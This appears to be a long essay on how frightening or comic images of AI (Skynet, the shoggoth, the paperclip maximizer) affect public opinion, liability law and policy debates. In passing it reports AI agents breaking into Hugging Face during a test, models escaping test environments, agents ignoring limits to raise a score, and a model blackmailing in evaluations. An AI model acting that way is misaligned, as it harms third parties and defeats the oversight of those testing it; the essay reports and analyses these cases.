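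In Field's survey, experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Of those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, 29 percent expected AIs to remain tools, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suspects that many skeptics have not encountered the serious arguments, partly because public debate offers them cartoonish versions like the Terminator. That could be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it and learn the terms.

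### Do frightening films make people afraid of AI?

The Terminator films have reached far more people than any article about AI risk, but their influence is difficult to study because researchers can't control who grows up watching them. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have caused some of that opposition, but people who watch a lot of science fiction also differ from other people in many ways, some of which could affect what they think of weapons.

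In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal reported a survey of the British public in which a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The researchers also described eight common stories about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked how people felt about each. Only two made people more excited than concerned, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it makes life longer.

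Even some of the hopeful stories worried people. The survey couldn't show where the worry came from, since films, news reports and people's own experience at work could all have contributed. It also took place years before ChatGPT. Many people have since used AI by typing to it, and the share who think AI means robots has probably fallen.

### What about the pictures?

The experiments on AI described here all used text. None of them compared an article illustrated with a metal skull to the same article with a photograph of a scientist, an explanation of chatbot training with the shoggoth to one without it, or the paperclip argument to a version about something less silly. Evidence about wording is a poor guide to the effect of pictures, because people can take in a picture without reading any of the text that might correct it.

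The experiments also paid people to read, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Outside an experiment, an image may have its largest effect by making someone open an article or scroll past it. A picture of a Terminator could double the number of people who read the argument without changing any reader's opinion. It could also make the article look like clickbait to serious readers, who might have understood the argument best. An experiment in which everyone has to read the article can't detect either effect.

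Most of the experiments measured people's views within minutes and didn't test whether the change lasted. Over several years, a person may see hundreds of pictures of robots above news stories. The pictures could gradually make "AI" and "robot" seem like the same thing, or people could stop noticing them. People also hear competing metaphors, such as AI as a demon and AI as just a tool, and an experiment that gives each person only one metaphor leaves out that competition.

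The samples are narrow too. Hou and colleagues studied English speakers in the United States who take surveys for money online, and who usually differ from the general population in age or education. The researchers collected all these data before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A comparison with Skynet may sound more believable to people who have heard about that attack.

Researchers could run a better experiment without much difficulty. They could publish the same accurate article about loss of control with a metal skull, a shoggoth, a portrait of a scientist or no picture, then record who opens it and ask readers how worried they are, both immediately and a month later. They should also ask what the article said, because a picture could lead readers to misunderstand it as a warning about robots that hate people, even if it didn't make them more worried.

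## How do these images reach law and policy?

A metaphor can shape a law without changing public opinion, because few people write and apply laws, and much of their work is comparing new things with old ones. A judge hearing a case about a chatbot has to use rules written for newspapers, search engines or household appliances.

*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, divides 55 analogies for AI into five groups. One group, which includes the shoggoth, describes what AI is, such as a brain, a product or an alien. The others describe how it works (an agent, a stochastic parrot), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what they use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) and its side effects (a pollutant). Maas warns about analogies that give a technology features it doesn't have, so he is too generous when he writes earlier that in some sense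 an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

### One comparison, from the laboratory to the courtroom

Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can have an effect: when engineers develop a technology, when scholars study its consequences, when officials decide which problems deserve attention, when they choose a remedy, and when legislators and courts settle the rules. The idea that a computer is just a tool could matter at every stage, though real examples come from different countries and decades.

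In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener founded, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. Research moved toward managing large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987. The US government, meanwhile, put $1 billion into a program to build "machines that think". The same Soviet campaigns also attacked genetics and linguistics, so politics probably held the field back more than the comparison between people and machines did.

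Scholars who think of AI as a tool will study how reliable it is and whether people use it properly. Officials will then hear mostly about faulty software and careless users, and few will ask whether a system might resist being switched off.

Officials will probably turn to product safety law for a remedy. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were discussing a bill to make companies responsible for designing "safe AI products", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Maas warns that comparing AI to a product can miss dangers that arise during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a law covering only products on sale would not have applied to the attack.

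In court, artists suing over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Their opponents replied that the models don't store such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A court will probably see copying if it accepts the first description, but may see nothing illegal if it accepts the second.

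Technical words can mislead lawyers in the same way. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "memorization". Researchers use the word when a model can produce something very close to its training data, which they can measure exactly. Some people outside the field thought it also covered imitating an artist's style, which those measurements don't include.

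### Four comparisons, four rules

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's servers without being told to. How the law should respond depends on what we think the agent is like.

| AI is like | Rule that seems to follow | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A product or tool | The maker pays for defects and the user pays for misuse | An agent can do harm without an obvious defect or misuse |
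| Nuclear weapons | Governments license developers and negotiate treaties | Models are easy to copy and have many peaceful uses |
| Electricity | Governments promote it and adopt safety codes | AI changes faster than the codes, and it can act |
| Something that acts by itself | Somebody must answer for acts that nobody ordered | The comparison doesn't settle who that should be |

The nuclear comparison can support opposite policies. People who think of Cold War treaties will want inspections and limits, while people who think of the race to build the first bomb will want to develop advanced AI before their rivals do. Maas lists both arms races and the spread of weapons among the concerns the comparison raises. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to CSIS's *Toward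 a Federal Framework*, the company also openly advocated licensing powerful models then, before US politics turned against regulation. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one, because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium but can't easily find every copy of an AI model. They would probably have to count the advanced chips that developers need.

Different comparisons can lead to the same rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Governments already require approval for new medicines, so a senator could support the bill by comparing AI to a medicine, without thinking of it as a bomb. We therefore can't tell from a law alone which image, if any, its drafters had in mind.

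### Who answers for an act nobody ordered?

The competitor in the example would have trouble under ordinary law because it might have to prove that someone was careless or that the agent was defective, and the developer would hold the evidence.

One solution is to extend the product comparison. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill for US states that treats the developer as the model's manufacturer, unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. But the institute admits in the bill's full text that product liability law developed around tangible goods and has given inconsistent results for software and AI. For catastrophic harm, it has drafted another bill that imposes strict liability, which means the developer pays even if nobody can prove negligence or a defect.

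Courts could also adapt the rules they apply to people. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence. The break-in would qualify, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether the model had criminal intentions.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put a similar idea into federal law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The competitor could then make a claim against the developer even though neither the developer nor its customer wanted a break-in. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.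 In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Legislators can agree that AI acts by itself and still choose opposite rules about who should bear the risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill filed in February 2026, would protect developers who publish certain safety documents and don't cause critical harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer whose model caused an unintended disaster could therefore have a good defense.

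Some bills combine several pictures of AI. A 2025 liability bill on the website of the Senate Judiciary Committee defines an AI system as any "software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that meets certain conditions, including being able to make predictions or decisions, or take actions, for "human- or machine-defined objectives". Under this definition, a tool can have objectives that a machine defined.

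The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies in a commentary that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $5 million safety test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for the whole accident would run it. But a developer with only $300 million could lose no more than that, so the test would save it just $3 million in expected losses, and it might skip the test. Liability therefore deters the largest disasters least. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and their tests wouldn't depend on what a company could afford to lose.

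### The "Terminator conundrum"

The clearest case of film imagery in policy concerns autonomous weapons. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the world would soon face the "Terminator Conundrum". If a machine with AI can kill, he asked, "How are we going to know what is in that vehicle's mind?" (Garamone, *Vice Chairman*).

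The phrase "Terminator conundrum" became popular, but there is little sign that it changed US policy. Defense One's *As AI advances, military leaders mull the 'Terminator conundrum'* (2016) noted that Pentagon rules already allowed only a human operator to order a strike. That August, Selva called leaving the decision to a machine "a fairly bright line that we are not willing to cross". Garamone (2016) reported the remark in an article that opened by retelling the plot of the *Terminator* films.

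International limits were less settled. Selva wanted to examine laws that might constrain such weapons, but he told an audience that "there will be violators", according to Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*. Officials named their disagreement after the Terminator, but a press report from that October, which Hot Air (2016) reposted, found no consensus inside the Pentagon about whether to seek international limits.

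It also drew attention to the wrong part of Selva's speech. At Brookings he had said that the military's databases were so large that it needed algorithms to sort them and identify changes in "a lethal battlespace". This was a fairly good description of the software that armed forces now use to help people choose targets. But sorting software is undramatic, and Breaking Defense (2016) illustrated its report on Selva's call for debate with the robot army from *Terminator 3*.

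Campaigners against autonomous weapons have deliberately used the same images. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants an international ban, has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, who tells people that not all robots will be as friendly as he is. When diplomats and campaigners met in Vienna in April 2024 to discuss regulation, there was a cut-out of a metallic robot at the entrance and a half-human, half-robot face on a wall (Nadibaidze 2024, *Visuals of AI in the military domain*).

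Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, thinks these images distract people from decision-support systems, which analyze data and advise soldiers. The images also make a robot uprising look inevitable, whereas people choose whether to develop decision-support software and how far to trust it. This criticism is convincing, because a treaty against machines that fire without human approval might do nothing about an officer who approves a program's suggestions without checking them. Stuart Russell, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, objects that references to the Terminator make these weapons seem like a problem for the future when armies are already using the technology.

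Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that familiar images get people involved. Young and Carpenter's survey, which linked frightening films to opposition to these weapons, weakly supports this. But Maas cites research that, in diplomacy, vivid descriptions of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, while similar framing worked less well against "killer robots". One likely reason is that campaigners against mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs, while campaigners against robots could only describe imagined future harms.

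### Floors, guardrails and races

Most metaphors in regulation debates are less dramatic. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a system for identifying them. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database by theme, compared the results with 82 studies of political language, and arrived at 49 "narrative frames", including war, journey, building and policing.

The paper examines how some of these frames could affect AI policy. A war has an enemy and only one winner, so talk of war can justify extreme measures and make compromise look like weakness. It can also convince people that a problem is serious. In a race, speed matters most, and it is easy to forget what happens to society after someone wins. But races also have rules, which a speaker could use to argue for regulation. An "arms race" combines the urgency of a race with the enemy of a war.

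A reader can apply Stone's system to a real text, though Stone doesn't measure how often speakers in AI debates use each frame. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs objects that no other industry gets to "police itself", and promises "real guardrails" and rules that are "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Beyer calls the outline a "roadmap". These metaphors come from policing, building and travel, and the announcement contains no monsters. It mentions models that "break out of test environments" but not Skynet, although the Associated Press had called the day of the alarm "Skynet Day".

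A letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups calls AI systems "products", but also describes models escaping human oversight and "even committing cybersecurity crimes". These comparisons fit together awkwardly, since products don't commit crimes. The groups seem to want both the strict rules that apply to products and the alarm that people feel about an escaped criminal.

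Stone has not yet tested whether different readers would sort the same metaphors the same way. And legislators say "floor" out of habit, so finding the word in a speech doesn't show that the metaphor influenced anyone.

### What moved the decision?

The best evidence that a metaphor changed an institution predates the current debate about AI. For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas links this to the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarizes his claim more cautiously, saying that the language helped justify those changes. The military would have needed to defend its networks whatever it called them, but a military command was an obvious choice for the job if the internet was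 a place where wars happen.

Lawmakers mostly attribute their positions on AI to real events. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a bill on AI safety, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. In a July 2026 release from her office, Representative Erin Houchin supported another bill by pointing out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Politicians may not know or admit everything that influences them, but these statements are better evidence of their motives than a film reference that happened to appear at the same time.

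In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* summed up Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene's opposition as "MTG vs. Skynet". The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, but many senators objected to taking power away from the states, and there is no evidence that the Skynet image changed a vote. Similarly, JD Vance already opposed heavy regulation when he made his Frankenstein remark, and he used the image to defend that position.

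President Trump's remarks are harder to interpret. On September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The word implies that someone is carrying out the hoax, so it shifts attention from the machines to the motives of the people giving the warning. The same day, AI-related stocks fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

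His tone then changed. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The stock market, the companies' warnings and the summer's incidents could all have contributed to the change, but there is no public evidence that an image did.

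The administration's actions also differed from its language. By early December, the task force had given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

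## Does frightening or comic imagery help or trivialize the case about AI risk?

A warning about AI can evidently spread without a striking image. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post didn't mention monsters, robots or paperclips. Two days later it had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini thought it might be the first warning of its kind to reach the general public.

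Coxon then had trouble saying how it would happen. Forlini complained that the post was vague and gave the public and regulators nothing to act on. Coxon admitted on X that he needed to work on this. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote, in a post quoted by the Associated Press in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026). When he spoke to CBS News for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared the development of AI to a film, saying it "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".

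### What a plain warning lacks

Coxon's difficulty comes partly from the subject. A superintelligence would plan better than the person describing it, just as a grandmaster plans better than a weaker chess player, who can expect to lose but can't predict the grandmaster's moves.

Specific scenarios also have drawbacks. Each added step makes a story easier to picture, so listeners may find it more believable even as it becomes less likely. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33 percent. A sixth such step lowers that to 26 percent. A critic can also attack one step and seem to have answered the whole worry. ABC News mentions researchers at the RAND Corporation who concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards. That conclusion is reassuring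 about one route to disaster but is little evidence about the others.

The paperclip maximizer has a motive and an outcome but no sequence of steps to defend. It is also easy to remember. Someone who has forgotten the term "instrumental convergence" can often work out the idea again from the paperclips, because making more of them takes more metal, including metal that belongs to other people. This advantage is plausible, but researchers haven't tested what people remember of the argument a month later.

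Images also give outsiders a starting point. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think films distort the danger, but they grant that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* have given the public familiar reference points for a loss of control. Stories in general have some experimental support. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked people what could go wrong with medical AI products. Among people who had read no stories, 79.1 percent of the answers were about privacy or well-being. People who had first read short stories about the products gave answers spread across all 17 types of harm in the study. But these were realistic stories about patients and doctors, so the result supports using concrete examples more than it supports using images of monsters.

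### "Sci-fi"

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that arguments for AI doomsday are unsound. He called them "sci-fi" and "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking". He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has presumably encountered the serious arguments.

Film villains and cartoon monsters make it easier to believe the criticism that AI risk is science fiction. If a listener first hears about AI risk through Skynet, "sci-fi" will sound like a fair description of everything that follows. The label doesn't show that any premise is false, but many people will stop listening before they hear the premises.

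Giving up the imagery might not help much. Coxon's post was a plain warning, and Gizmodo still called him an "AI doomlord" in a headline. Much of the ridicule seems to be a reaction to the claim itself, which sounds absurd to many people even when stated soberly.

### Looking for the wrong machine

Some critics also complain that these images lead people to look for robots and hatred and to overlook ordinary software. The journalist Franzen's (2026) article *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* is illustrated with a ChatGPT-made picture of a robot staring at some knives. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it and would not set out to exterminate us. This argument works better against Skynet than against the paperclip maximizer, which does not aim to exterminate anyone.

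Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to harm others, and images of rogue machines leave those people out. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks this omission has done real damage. He argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole risk. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. People who laugh at Skynet might take that danger seriously.

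It is less clear how many skeptics films have misled. Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many named other priorities, and 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 5 percent said that AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough, which is roughly the objection one would expect from people who got their idea of AI risk from Skynet. People don't always know where their doubts come from, but this misunderstanding seems to be a minor cause of disagreement.

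Part of the problem is which stories people choose, since fiction can also direct attention to ordinary software. Ali Crawford argues in an op-ed, summarized in CSET's *Science Fiction Won't Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will* (2025), that the true danger is corporate systems that quietly change how people behave, and uses *Black Mirror*, *Her* and the game *Cyberpunk 2077* to make the case.

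### Free advertising?

A company that compares its product to a demon also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The Associated Press reported that some people suspect AI companies of describing worst cases to make their own work seem important. Guerrero-Saade thinks such talk helps them recruit.

Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He also claimed that many executives soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. If fear were mainly a sales technique, they would have little reason to soften it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,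 publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company would be unlikely to advertise that it lacks such a plan.

This is good evidence that some of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still attract investors. The choice of image matters. Skynet is impressive engineering until it turns on people, and a military buyer might want a system with the same abilities. The paperclip maximizer is much worse publicity because it makes its designers look foolish.

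### Does it distract from present harms?

The most common political objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

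For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, we can ask whether it happened, whether the talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI certainly rose, growing nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry about AI. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they are in debates about other industries, though tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks. Academics and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

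Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

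The second premise depends on attention being fixed, so that more for one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this and call the whole argument "largely unsupported". They accept that some distraction is possible, since for example removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a takeover.

One of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The researchers' political examples are out of date. Several proposals in Congress now deal with loss of control, so the fourth effect is more real than it was in 2024. Their doubts about the second premise have held up better, since Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms.

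The analysis covers talk of existential risk in general, but images may compete for attention more than arguments do. A long article can discuss both biased loan software and human extinction, but it usually has only one picture at the top. If that picture is a metal skull, the most visible place on the page goes to extinction rather than biased lending.

### A side effect on the models

Frightening stories may also affect AI systems, because language models learn from them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and gave them dilemmas with one good and one bad choice. The ordinary model made the bad choice 45 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI, 31 percent for one trained on very little text about AI, and 9 percent for one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI.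 Anthropic researchers also suspect that an earlier Claude model learned from science fiction how AIs are supposed to behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs. The benefit of good examples is clearer than the damage from bad ones. In Tice and colleagues' study, the extra bad examples made no difference on a second set of questions, and after further training as an assistant, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. To make the model that saw little text about AI, they filtered out sober safety research as well as stories about evil robots, so the results don't show that training a model on plain warnings is any better than training it on frightening stories.

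### A joke, a monster and a film villain

The paperclip maximizer uses a comic example to make a serious argument. It works well in a classroom or a long conversation, where someone can explain the argument, but badly in a list. The Associated Press story opened with a list of things AI might do: design an unstoppable disease, start a nuclear war or turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories. A reader who doesn't know the thought experiment will take the third item as a forecast and may then trust the first two less.

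The shoggoth suits people who already work with language models, and reminds them that a friendly manner is weak evidence about what a system will do. But outsiders need the image explained, and insiders soon stop finding it alarming when they keep it on their desks as a soft toy.

Skynet needs no explanation, but it also makes people think of androids, and commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether that puts people off. Nobody has tested the three images side by side on different audiences, so advice about which to use rests on impressions like these. It still seems reasonable for a teacher with an hour to use the paperclips, and for a radio guest with 30 seconds to use Skynet and add a quick correction about the androids.

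### Tiger cubs, aliens and plainer words

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used a gentler image in a 2025 CBS interview. He compared people to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The cub is a better image than the demon in one important way, because the owner raises it and its good behavior now is poor evidence of how it will behave as an adult.

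Everyone knows that a tiger cub grows into a dangerous animal, so comparing AI to one assumes that AI will become dangerous too, which researchers dispute. Tigers are also less intelligent than their owners. Zoos keep adult tigers safely behind fences, but a superintelligence would be best at getting around that kind of precaution.

Stuart Russell illustrates complacency about AI in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a joke in which a superior alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. The joke works well against people who say that superintelligence is too far away to think about, since nobody would ignore such an email because of the date. It is less convincing to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, because it takes the arrival for granted. Like the demon, it also leaves out the companies,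 which are building AI and could decide to stop.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tried blunter language in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking interview about the book's ideas, describes AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted" and as ending up with "alien drives". "Grown" is still a metaphor, but it fits the way training works, whereas "alien" brings back some of the monster imagery.

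The book's title contains no image, but its certainty causes a different problem. Readers who think disaster is possible but far from certain can reject the claim without opening the book. Kraus (2025) raised an objection of this kind in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. MIRI has also published a more sober statement online, which predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. That wording is hard to mock, but it gives readers nothing to picture.

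### What the message tests found

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, discussed the arguments with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

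The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, which was only one step up among the seven ranges participants could choose from. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
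| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which is encouraging for anyone explaining the subject to outsiders. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and only about half the audience completed both surveys. No comparison group heard the same case with more or less imagery. The results show that an hour of argument can change some minds, but not whether the book's language contributed.

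In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

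Extinction came last in this test, behind jobs, but some theme had to, and the extinction messages may still have persuaded people. Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame the result on people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. Yet they also praise *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for changing public opinion. They explain in a footnote that viewers could connect the film to Hiroshima and to their own memories of the Second World War. If that is right, the extinction messages in 2025 lacked a real event that people could connect them to.

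Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard it, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives.

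Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is plausible, because an actual break-in is better evidence than an executive's opinion. Participants still responded to the incident by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. In the first round, people supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those policies may not need a frightening image.

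Opinion outside the focus groups was moving too. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll dated September 9, in which 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics accuse the Democratic-aligned firm of asking leading questions about AI. The poll also can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from everything else that year. Fortune (2026) points out that most Americans had turned against data centers in February and March, so he had an audience that earlier whistleblowers lacked. According to Gizmodo, Coxon attributed his success to timing and mentioned the recent escapes from test environments.

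Using real incidents instead of monsters has drawbacks. Campaigners have to wait for one to happen, and a single vivid break-in can persuade people of more than it proves, because they judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. The July attack is strong evidence that agents will ignore limits to get a better score, but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone. A speaker who moves from the first claim to the second still has to supply the argument that connects them.
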